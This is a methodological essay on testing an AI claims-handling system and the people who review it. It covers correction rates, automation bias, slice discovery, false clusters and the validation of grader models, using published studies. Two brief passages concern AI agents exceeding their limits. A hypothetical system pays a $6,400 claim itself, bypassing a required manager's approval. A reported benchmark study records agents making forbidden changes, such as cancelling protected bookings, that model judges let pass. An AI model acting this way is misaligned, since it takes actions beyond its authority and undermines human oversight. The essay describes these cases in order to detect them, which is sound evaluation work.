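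Changes to wording are hard to separate from changes to reasons. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies clinicians' edits to notes that AI tools drafted from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. It counts a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as language and style. In a claims letter, changing "the hose burst" to "the hose probably burst" weakens a material claim, so the insurer should log it as a rewritten reason. Even with a written scheme and several rounds of practice, the study's eight coders reached only moderate agreement (average Cohen's kappa 0.57). The insurer should have two people classify the same sample of changes and discuss their differences before it relies on the counts.

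### Why edit distance measures effort

A program can measure changes without classifying them. The usual measure is edit distance, the fewest characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. Adding "not" to "Your claim is covered" reverses the decision but takes only four characters, counting the space, which is less than 0.3% of a 1,500-character letter. Rewriting the opening paragraph in a friendlier tone might take 300 characters without changing the substance.

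Edit distance measures how much someone typed reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of how serious the fault was. It also leaves out the time a handler spends reading a file before changing one word.

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, show how far the amount of text reviewers edit can differ from how much they change its meaning. Ten junior doctors edited two summaries for each of 100 hospital stays, one written by physicians and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary.

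| | Model's summaries | Physicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The first row is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer version. For the second, a program converted each version into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between the two lists. Nearly a third of the model's text changed, but its overall meaning hardly did. The second measure isn't a reliable guide to the seriousness of an error either, since one wrong dose may make little difference to the overall meaning of a long summary.

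Less editing also didn't mean fewer remaining errors. Senior doctors, who also didn't know who or what had written each summary, then compared the edited versions. They rated the model's summaries as more complete but slightly worse for invented or mistaken content. The physicians' version had less of this content in 26% of comparisons, the model's had less in 9.5%, and the rest showed no difference. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but a reviewer with three minutes can still miss a mistake in fluent text.

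Classifying the edits gives a better picture of what reviewers do. In the 200 notes that Guo and colleagues examined, clinicians had made 713 separate edits, each covering one or more sentences. An edit could belong to several categories:

| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
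| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language and style | 7.2% |

Most edits concerned medical content. One changed a twice-daily dose from "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", replacing a meaningless dose of an epilepsy drug with a usable one. The sample included only edited notes, so we can't tell from it how often clinicians accept a draft unchanged. The researchers also didn't check whether the drafts were wrong or the edits were right.

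Reviewers sometimes change content that isn't wrong. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports why 30 clinicians changed such drafts. Seventeen mentioned accuracy, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidence requirements, and 26 mentioned professional style or ease of reading. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as protection in case the patient turned out to have it. Oncologists added details of consent discussions because billing rules require them. An insurer that counted all such changes as errors would underrate its system, and engineers who trained the system to make these changes itself might teach it one handler's habits.

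### What a 15% correction rate can mean

The reference answers make it possible to check the handlers' changes. Of the system's 340 decisions, 66 needed a different conclusion. In 30 of these the system had chosen the wrong state, and the other 36 were premature. The handlers changed the conclusion in 51 cases:

| | Handler changed the conclusion | Handler left it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a different conclusion | 39 | 27 | 66 |
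| Was already right | 12 | 262 | 274 |
| Total | 51 | 289 | 340 |

Three rates follow from the table:

Correction rate = changed conclusions / all decisions = 51/340 = 15%

Correction recall = needed changes made / all decisions that needed a change = 39/66 = 59%

Correction precision = needed changes made / all changes made = 39/51 = 76%

The correction rate alone says very little, because very different reviewers can produce the same one. Each of these reviewers changes 51 conclusions:

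| Reviewer | Needed changes | Unneeded changes | Recall | Precision | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only wrong decisions | 51 | 0 | 77% | 100% | 15 |
| The insurer's handlers | 39 | 12 | 59% | 76% | 39 |
| Picks cases at random | 10 | 41 | 15% | 20% | 97 |

The last column assumes that every needed change leads to the right conclusion. The insurer's handlers reduce the number of wrong decisions from 66 to 39, while the random reviewer raises it to 97. But a handler may notice a wrong conclusion and replace it with another, for example by changing a premature "covered" to "not covered" when the file supports neither. The tester should also record how many of the 39 changes match the reference answer.

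If the correction rate drops from 15% to 8% after an update, the system may have improved, or reviewers may have begun to trust it and stopped reading closely. Even a rate of zero could mean either that the system is perfect or that reviewers approve everything.

Approval is weak evidence that a decision is correct, for the same reason. Of the 289 decisions the handlers approved, 27 (9.3%) were wrong. If the insurer reused approved decisions as reference answers for its next test, it would count correct decisions on those 27 claims as errors.

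Precision and recall from the test can help the insurer interpret corrections after release, when it has no reference answers. If handlers change 100 of 1,000 live decisions, a precision of 76% means that about 76 of the changes were needed. At a recall of 59%, those 76 are about 59% of all the wrong decisions, so about 129 decisions were wrong. This estimate holds only if handlers are as accurate in their ordinary work as in the test, but they may read more carefully when they know they are taking part in a test.

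### Automation bias and its opposite

A handler may miss an error because the claim is difficult, but the system's answer can also cause the miss. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite available information that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a handler signs an unjustified denial. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a handler might not notice that the plumber's report is missing because the system wrote a confidently worded letter without it.

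The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes ignore it even when it is right. In the insurer's test, automation bias would lower recall and aversion would lower precision. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that people rely too much on a system more often when tasks are complex or time is short, and show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for a decision. People are also more likely to reject a system after watching it repeat the same mistake.

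### Sixteen clinics in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied an AI adviser at sixteen clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinicians entered their notes and could press a button to get comments from GPT-4o. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits from 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them. The clinicians adopted that advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, or 58% in all. They followed only about 22% of the beneficial advice.

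The two rates are hard to compare, so they are weak evidence that people are drawn to bad advice. The researchers later audited the 37 cases with major safety concerns. Many were judgment calls, and in most the tool's fault was an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who left the note unchanged could therefore count as adopting bad advice or as ignoring good advice. Both rates may partly reflect a reluctance to change a finished note, and clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all visits. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

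Ignoring good advice was the more common problem. In 362 visits, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the tool, compared with 67 in which they followed harmful advice.

A later version of the tool, which gave its advice automatically, produced a similar pattern. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at sixteen clinics of the same network, in which a panel examined 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. The panel rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6%. At least 634 of those 716 responses must have been to advice that the panel considered safe and appropriate. This suggests that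 clinicians relied on the tool too little more often than too much.

A tool can give harmful advice that some clinicians adopt without doing harm overall. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared care with and without the tool across 39,849 visits in the same network and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which made the model, or for the company that runs the clinics. In the randomized trial, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, but treatment failed in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't have it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favored the tool, but not by enough to rule out chance.

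The clinics also differ from the insurer because clinicians wrote their own assessment before the AI commented on it, whereas the insurer's handlers start from the AI's letter. The AI's errors therefore remain if a handler changes nothing, but clinicians who made no changes usually kept an assessment made without the AI.

### Child-welfare calls and court cases

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how people respond to wrong scores in real decisions. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, and for the highest-risk calls it displayed a "mandatory" flag that they could override only with a supervisor's approval. The program sometimes calculated its inputs incorrectly, so some workers saw the wrong score.

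De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores. Workers had investigated 66% of all flagged calls but only 57% of those flagged in error. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the score was too low and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the workers had good reasons for departing from the score.

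The workers could make these corrections because they had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after such a tool is in use would do as well.

This result is limited because a score counts as "wrong" if it differs from what the program would have shown with correct inputs, and even the correct score may be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. The workers also investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged calls, although some may have deserved an investigation anyway.

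Judges who receive risk scores for defendants also override them often. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and finds little evidence that judges rely on the scores too much. In the first randomized field trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without scores. Overriding a score does not always improve the decision. In a study of 62 judges, only some made better decisions than the algorithm. The others were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address was not a strong sign of future misconduct.

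These studies suggest that reviewers need evidence of their own, so handlers need the claim file and enough time to read it. A handler who sees only the finished letter can check little beyond its wording. The studies don't establish a single rate of automation bias that the insurer could apply to its own handlers.

### Testing the reviewers on known cases

The insurer can measure its handlers' correction skills in the same run that tests the system:

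1. Hide the reference answers, the outcome of each claim and the number of wrong decisions.
2. Add some outputs with errors that the tester has planted, mixed in with unaltered ones.
3. Assign claims at random to two ways of working. In one, handlers see the system's answer from the start. In the other, they first record their own decision from the file.
4. Compare each change with the reference answer, and report recall and precision for each kind of error.

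Planted errors are useful for testing whether reviewers catch rare but serious faults. The tester might replace a clause with one from an old policy, or remove the plumber's report and keep the letter that relies on it. Suppose handlers find 18 of 20 wrong clauses but only 8 of 20 missing reports. The insurer then knows that review offers little protection against premature decisions. But if half of the outputs contain planted errors, handlers will become more suspicious than in ordinary work. The tester should also report results for planted and natural errors separately, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the system's own mistakes.

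Judging first gives handlers an opinion that the system hasn't influenced, but it takes longer and may not improve the result. Suppose that handlers in each group review all 340 decisions:

| | See the system's answer first | Judge first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected (of 66) | 39 | 48 |
| Right decisions spoiled (of 274) | 12 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions left | 39 | 38 |

When handlers judge first, recall rises from 59% to 73%, but they also impose more of their own mistakes, and the total number of mistakes hardly changes. The insurer might still prefer this approach if most of the extra corrections reverse wrong denials, which cost more than wrong payments. If it looked only at recall, it would greatly overestimate the benefit.

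Judging first also reveals automation bias directly. If a handler writes "covered", sees the system's wrong "not covered" and switches, the system has caused the error. The record should therefore lock the first answer. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution in their study of hospital decisions. Annotators could write their own correction first, and they saw the model's draft only after locking their ratings of its effects.

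Changes to wording have no reference answer, so a second handler can compare the original and edited letters in random order, without knowing which is which, as the senior doctors did with the edited hospital summaries.

### When the system continues after a correction

If a handler only edits a finished letter, the correction ends the matter. In longer cases the system reads the correction and carries on, so the tester also needs to know what it does next. In the hospital study, Chen and colleagues tested this:

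1. They found the first decision in each run that a model judge considered a serious error.
2. They kept everything up to that point and continued the run in four ways. The system received no feedback, a bare instruction to reconsider, a structured correction, or the same correction as ordinary prose.
3. The structured correction stated the problem, the right action and the medical reason for it.
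4. Annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the next two decisions of each version for 150 such errors, without knowing which feedback the system had received.

| Feedback | Original error resolved | New potentially unsafe problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Telling the system to reconsider was hardly better than giving it no feedback, because the instruction didn't identify what was wrong. Explaining the error produced the improvement, regardless of format. Explanations in prose resolved 72.6% of the errors.

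But the corrected runs were not all safe. After a structured correction, 39.6% of the cases ended with the error resolved, a defensible next decision and no new unsafe problem. In another 21.4%, the system fixed the error but then ran into a new unsafe problem. Annotators judged that only 9% of the corrections introduced a risk themselves. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Statements unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection.

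The evidence for this side effect is weaker than the evidence for the benefit. The difference in new problems is 10.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 19.1. The physician-based ratings also confirmed only 84 of the 150 original decisions as errors, so many corrections addressed decisions that may have been acceptable. But among the 84 confirmed errors, the difference in new problems was about the same (11 points), and the advantage in resolving the error grew to 54 points. A model drafted the corrections, and the annotators considered 72% of them clinically valid, so an experienced doctor's corrections might work better.

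The insurer can run the same test on the washing-machine claim. If the system denies it, one handler could reply "rejected, please reconsider". Another could write that the exclusion for worn parts applies to the hose but not the floor, that the claim is therefore covered, and that a manager must approve the payment. The tester should score everything the system does next on all the measures. A system that accepts the correction and immediately pays the $6,400 itself has corrected the claim's outcome but violated the rule that a manager must approve the payment.

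## Where corrections cluster, and what a cluster means

The insurer's handlers changed the conclusion in 51 of the system's 340 decisions. If most of those changes involve one kind of claim, they may share a fixable cause. To look for such clusters, the insurer compares correction rates between slices, which are groups of cases that share a feature, such as a document type or a region.

### Slices named in advance

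The simplest method is to list the slices before looking at any corrections. The list might include the document a decision rests on, the policy clause, the region, the size of the claim and the handler who reviewed it. One of the insurer's slices contains the decisions that rest on a photographed repair estimate:

| Decision rests on | Conclusions changed | Decisions | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
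| A photographed repair estimate | 24 | 60 | 40.0% |
| Other evidence | 27 | 280 | 9.6% |
| Total | 51 | 340 | 15.0% |

The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17 to 43. If the 51 changes were spread at random among the 340 decisions, the slice would contain nine on average, and 24 or more only about once in 12 million trials. At the 9.6% rate seen outside the slice, handlers would have changed about six of its 60 decisions, so roughly 18 changes need an explanation.

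This test assumes the decisions are independent. If 20 of the 60 came from one flooded apartment block, a single misreading could account for many of the changes. In that case, the insurer should deal out all the decisions from a block together instead of one at a time.

The size of a difference matters as well as its statistical significance, because with enough data even a one-point gap is significant. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that reports a slice only if its difference is both large enough and statistically significant. The tool lists slices defined by the fewest features first because they are the easiest to understand.

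### Searching for slices that nobody named

A list made in advance can miss the feature that matters. Slice-discovery algorithms look for it by grouping similar cases. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built for images and medical signals, has three steps:

1. Embed. A model turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar lists. It can also turn phrases into lists of the same kind.
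2. Cluster. The algorithm assumes that each case belongs to one of several groups. Each group has its own typical numbers, correct answers and system answers. The algorithm adjusts the groups until they make the observed data as probable as possible.
3. Describe. For each group, the algorithm averages the lists, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a large collection.

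In the second step, the probability of a case is the sum over all groups *j* of:

P(*j*) × P(numbers | *j*) × [P(correct answer | *j*) × P(system's answer | *j*)]^γ

A higher γ gives more weight to whether the system made the same kind of error and less to whether the cases look alike.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known slice on which the model did badly. Domino found 36% of those slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

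People can also misread what an algorithm finds. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer-science students groups of photos on which an object-recognition model often failed. The students described each group in words, for example "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then gathered new photos that fit each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its usual level. Of the descriptions they could check, 73% were correct for groups found by Domino, 49% for groups found by another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random collections was statistically significant.

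Groups of photos that looked coherent were no more likely to reveal a real fault. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fit the student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. The three students who saw the same group all described it the same way only 25% of the time.

This probably happens because these algorithms look for errors, so they can pick out the few failures from a kind of case the model usually handles well. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats each discovered slice as a hypothesis to check on the complete group. Suppose a search returns 12 corrected decisions, all about damaged ceilings. The tester should find every ceiling claim, including the uncorrected ones. If there are 120, the correction rate is only 10%, below the overall rate of 15%.

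### Grouping the reviewers' reasons

Corrections can also be grouped by the reasons handlers wrote for them. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) groups the failures of AI agents in this way, except that a language model writes the explanations. The program links failures with similar causes and drafts a description of each group. It accepts a description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. The program produced 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to a failure and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones, so about one wrong description in six still seemed to fit.

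Reading a sample of corrections by hand can be enough to find a cluster. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026), annotators corrected language models' rewrites of comments from a French public consultation. They changed between 20.3% and 29.9% of the rewrites, depending on the model. The researchers read 100 of the corrected rewrites and found that in 72% the model had added analysis or a conclusion that the citizen never wrote. This was the most common fault for all four models, so switching between them would not have removed it. After the researchers trained a smaller model on the corrected texts, it made this mistake in 2% of the outputs they checked.

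A person and a program can also find clusters together. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used a program to choose which examples to label as inside or outside a given slice. In a set of online comments, a few hundred labels were enough to recognize the slices about women or Christians, which share obvious words. Comments that had drawn a "sad" or "disagree" reaction were much harder to recognize. An insurer would likewise find a cluster of claims that mention mold sooner than a cluster of letters with poor explanations.

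### How a search produces false clusters

Suppose the insurer records ten features of each decision, each with four possible values. That makes 40 slices defined by one feature and 720 defined by two. If no slice truly differed from the rest, testing all 760 at the usual 5% level would produce up to about 38 false alarms. Chung and colleagues calculate that even eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one.

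The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of false clusters to expect among those reported. It uses each slice's p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the feature had no connection with the corrections:

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*th smallest with *k* × 0.10/760, where 0.10 is the share of false clusters that the insurer will tolerate.
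3. Find the largest *k* that meets its threshold, and report that slice and every slice ranked before it.

The slice with photographed estimates has a p-value of about 0.00000008, far below even the first threshold of 0.00013. A region where handlers changed 6 of 15 decisions would also have a correction rate of 40%, but its p-value would be about 0.015. That would be significant in a single test at the 5% level, but it is far above the stricter thresholds.

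Small slices produce the most extreme rates, so a ranking by raw rate tends to put noise at the top. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each rate toward the overall rate, most strongly where there is little data. One way is to add 40 imaginary decisions to every slice, six of them changed, to match the overall 15%:

| Changed decisions | Raw rate | Rate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 60 | 40% | 30/100 = 30% |
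| 6 of 15 | 40% | 12/55 = 22% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 8/45 = 18% |

The number 40 is a choice. A statistician can instead estimate it from how much the slices vary beyond what chance would produce.

The third safeguard is to check the pattern in a second sample. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) simulated tests with no real patterns and counted how often a search still reported one. In the simulation with the most candidate slices, 41, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reported at least one false pattern 4.6% of the time. Requiring the difference to reappear in separate cases, in the same direction and by at least ten points, cut the rate to 1.4%. The researchers' own method, which compares real slices with randomly shuffled decoys, did worse, at 23.0% before the second check and 8.5% after it.

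These safeguards also hide real faults. With 75 to 80 cases in each half, the decoy method confirmed a true difference of 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations. It reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points. A small test that finds no clusters is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

If the insurer found the photographed estimates through a search, it should review a new batch of such claims alongside other claims. The correction rate for the new batch will probably be below 40%, because a search tends to turn up groups of claims whose rates were high partly by luck.

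### Five causes of a real cluster

A cluster that survives these tests shows where handlers make changes, but several different causes could produce it:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty extraction: the system misreads figures in photographs | Replace each photograph with a typed copy and run the claim again | More decisions match the reference answers |
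| Missing source: people who photograph an estimate often send no plumber's report | Compare claims with and without the report | The rate is high only where the report is missing |
| Unclear clause | Have several handlers decide the same claims | They agree on the facts but disagree on the decision |
| Strict reviewer | Have several handlers review the same outputs | One handler changes far more than the others |
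| A group of people treated differently | Change only the claimant's name or address, then repeat both the run and the review | The system's decision or the handlers' changes depend on the group |

The first check also works in reverse. The tester can take claims with typed estimates that the system decided correctly, photograph the estimates and run the claims again. New errors would be strong evidence that the photographs cause the problem. Huang and colleagues use the same idea with agents. They build new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the setting. They attribute the error to the agent's general behavior only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the tasks, with a minimum of three tasks.

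Causes can overlap. For instance, tenants might photograph their estimates more often than homeowners. A fault in reading photographs would then hurt tenants more, even if the system ignored who they were. The insurer can check this by comparing correction rates for tenants and homeowners among claims with typed estimates. If the gap disappears there, better photo reading should remove most of it, but if it remains, something else is also causing errors in tenants' claims.

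Two slices with high rates may also share one fault. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that repairing a model's errors on one slice also improved its performance on overlapping slices. The insurer should fix the best-supported cause first, then measure the other slices again before working on them.

### Strict reviewers or difficult cases?

Suppose handler A reviewed 30 of the 60 decisions and changed 18, while B and C reviewed 15 each and changed 3 each. A may be stricter, or may have received harder claims. Assigning claims at random makes the second explanation less likely. A more direct check is to give all three handlers the same 20 decisions, without showing them each other's changes:

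| Changes among the same 20 decisions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A changes 12, B and C change 4 each | A is stricter. |
| Each changes 8, mostly the same ones | A's original claims were harder. |
| Each changes 8, mostly different ones | The clause is unclear, or the handlers are inconsistent. |

The reference answers can then show whether a strict handler is catching errors that the others miss.

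A pilot of AI-written clinic notes shows how hard it is to separate these explanations afterwards. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI tool in July and August 2024 to draft notes from recorded visits, then edited the drafts. The median share of words changed was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine).

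One or two heavy editors could have made the otolaryngology figure four times that of family practice, even if the tool is no worse at otolaryngology. The pilot included only three otolaryngologists, and their figure comes from 21 notes, compared with 571 in family practice. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, a much wider spread than the gap between the two specialties.

The quality ratings are also evidence against a fault in the tool. Physicians checked some of their drafts for omissions, invented content, wrongly included details and bias. The otolaryngologists gave the top score to all 26 drafts they rated. These may not be the same notes as the 21, and the physicians were judging drafts of their own visits, so the evidence is indirect. Still, it suggests that much of the editing reflected personal style or the habits of the specialty.

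Research on why clinicians edit such drafts makes this more plausible. Guo and colleagues found that adding specialty-specific details was one of five main types of edit. In their interviews, clinicians whose notes faced closer billing and legal scrutiny said they put more effort into rewriting them. Separating specialty from personal style in the pilot would have required several otolaryngologists to edit the same drafts.

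### Slices that nobody corrects

Because reviewers miss errors, a slice with a low correction rate can still have a serious fault. Suppose handlers changed 3 of the insurer's 30 decisions on files without a plumber's report. That 10% correction rate looks ordinary, so a search based on corrections would miss the slice even if the reference answers show that 15 of the 30 decisions were premature.

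Missing information is especially likely to go unnoticed. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that a reviewer can spot an omission only by recognizing what is absent. In the Davis pilot, omissions were the most common fault, affecting 18% of the rated drafts. Of the notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged, and the data can't show how many of those lacked something important.

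The problem grows after release if handlers review only some decisions. In *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) study how to choose which outputs to send to an expensive reviewer. Their method estimates how likely the reviewer is to change each output and selects the most likely ones, after allowing for cost. It learns only from the outputs it selects, so in live use nobody sees the errors among the rest. The researchers could count missed errors only because their test questions had known answers.

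The insurer should therefore also draw a random sample of uncorrected decisions from every slice, including slices with no corrections at all. A second handler should decide each sampled claim from the file before seeing the system's answer. The insurer should then add any errors to the count for that slice, weighted by the number of uncorrected decisions the sample represents. If the second handler finds 4 errors in a random 20 of a slice's 200 uncorrected decisions, the slice probably contains about 40 uncorrected errors.

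## Errors in the graders and in the sample

The insurer's scores can be inaccurate because graders can misjudge individual claims, and a different set of 400 claims would have given somewhat different scores. Testing more claims reduces the influence of chance, but it doesn't make a biased grader more accurate.

### What each kind of grader can see

| Grader | What it can check | What it tends to miss |
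|---|---|---|
| Comparison of end states | Every record in the database | Skipped checks and misleading letters |
| Rule applied to the log | Any event for which someone wrote a test | Faults nobody anticipated, and the meaning of text |
| Model judge | Tone, meaning and reasoning in the text it receives | Facts outside that text, and forbidden actions in polite conversations |
| Person | The whole file, including clauses that need judgment | Missing documents, and mistakes in fluent text when time is short |

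In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) compared graders on 400 runs of a simulated support desk. In 100 runs, a script handled the request correctly. Each of the other 300 contained one planted fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Eight rules caught every fault of four types but none of the other two types, which no rule covered. A small model judge that checked every step caught every case where the script fetched the wrong document, a fault the rules missed, but only 9 of 50 replies with an invented promise.

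A second judge read only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge couldn't have detected them from what it read. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, and it flagged the correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting a judge's flag rate on the correct originals from its flag rate on the faulty copies.

A judge can also detect a fault without affecting the result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's food-ordering agent. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automatic quality gate failed none of the conversations. In a larger set, the model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Its scoring form had no category for errors in the order or its confirmation, so nearly all of those notes ended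 up under "brand voice". The gate also did not use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only for a crash or a broken hard-coded check.

### Four graders and 2,160 conversations

In a November 2026 study, Im tested whether different graders reach the same conclusions about the same conversations. Two agent models attempted 90 airline and shop tasks from τ²-bench three times each, under four arrangements of safeguards. Four graders scored all 2,160 conversations:

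- A program compared the end state of the database with the reference.
- A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript and the tool calls.
- The same judge read them again with the company's policy added.
- A simple rule, based on Im's fourfold table of actions, checked whether the task called for a change to the data and whether one occurred.

When the judge graded a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its verdict matched the end-state comparison on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the end-state comparison failed, and failed only 17 of those that the comparison passed.

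To find out which grader was right, two people labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing any grader's verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing data. They worked independently and then settled their disagreements. The table shows how often each grader matched the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations:

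| Grader | Task | Policy | Decision about changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state comparison | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Model judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

On the task and on the decision about changing data, the judge did little better than answering "yes" every time. On policy, no grader did better than answering "compliant" every time. The judge's errors were mostly lenient. In 39.9% of conversations it passed a task that the annotators had marked as failed, and in 1.8% it failed a task that they had marked as passed.

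The sample contained 11 confirmed forbidden changes, such as cancelling a booking that the policy protected. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy, while the simple rule and the end-state comparison caught all of them. Im then tried stronger judges and gave every judge the full transcripts, some of which the first test had shortened:

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
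|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| End-state comparison | 0 | 9 |

When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures. Testing it only on known violations would have shown no errors.

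The two human annotators also had trouble judging policy compliance. They agreed on 74% of conversations, but because both answered "compliant" most of the time, the kappa formula puts chance agreement at about 63%. The resulting kappa of 0.306 makes their agreement look worse than it was. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.595. Either way, the policy column in the first table is the least reliable.

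The safeguards also relied on a grader that had too little information. In three of the four arrangements, a second model checked each proposed change, but this did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one case, the checker rejected a valid order change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was pending. The order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, and the checker received only the first 800 characters.

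The study has several limits. The agents and the main judge date from April 2025, and all the judges came from OpenAI. The two annotators were Im, the study's only author, and a coworker. Eleven forbidden changes are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely.

The simple rule was certain to catch every forbidden change, because it must be told in advance whether a case calls for a change, and the study used the same information to define a forbidden change. Its low number of false alarms is better evidence that it is useful. The insurer knows whether each of its known cases calls for a change, but after release someone would have to specify this for each type of request.

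### Validating a judge and correcting its rate

The judge's 98.2% consistency does not measure whether it is right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges and found that highly consistent judges often had a severe bias toward answers in a particular position. For all 21, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement.

Judges also err in different directions. Im's main judge was too lenient, while the judge in Chen and colleagues' hospital study rated about twice as many decisions potentially unsafe as the physicians did. *CompliBench* (2026) found that judges of policy compliance both penalized compliant replies and overlooked real violations. The insurer therefore has to validate a judge on its own cases, as with the grounding scorers that did well on one dataset and badly on another.

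Suppose a model judge checks 2,000 of the insurer's letters for promises that the policy doesn't support, and flags 80 (4%). To validate it, handlers label a separate sample of letters from the same source. They shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labeling form displayed the verdict, which the researchers concede may have drawn labels toward it. The handlers' labels give two rates:

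- Sensitivity is the share of faulty letters that the judge flags. If it flags 30 of 60, sensitivity is 0.5.
- Specificity is the share of sound letters that it passes. If it passes 198 of 200, specificity is 0.99.

The judge's flags include the faulty letters it catches and the sound letters it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

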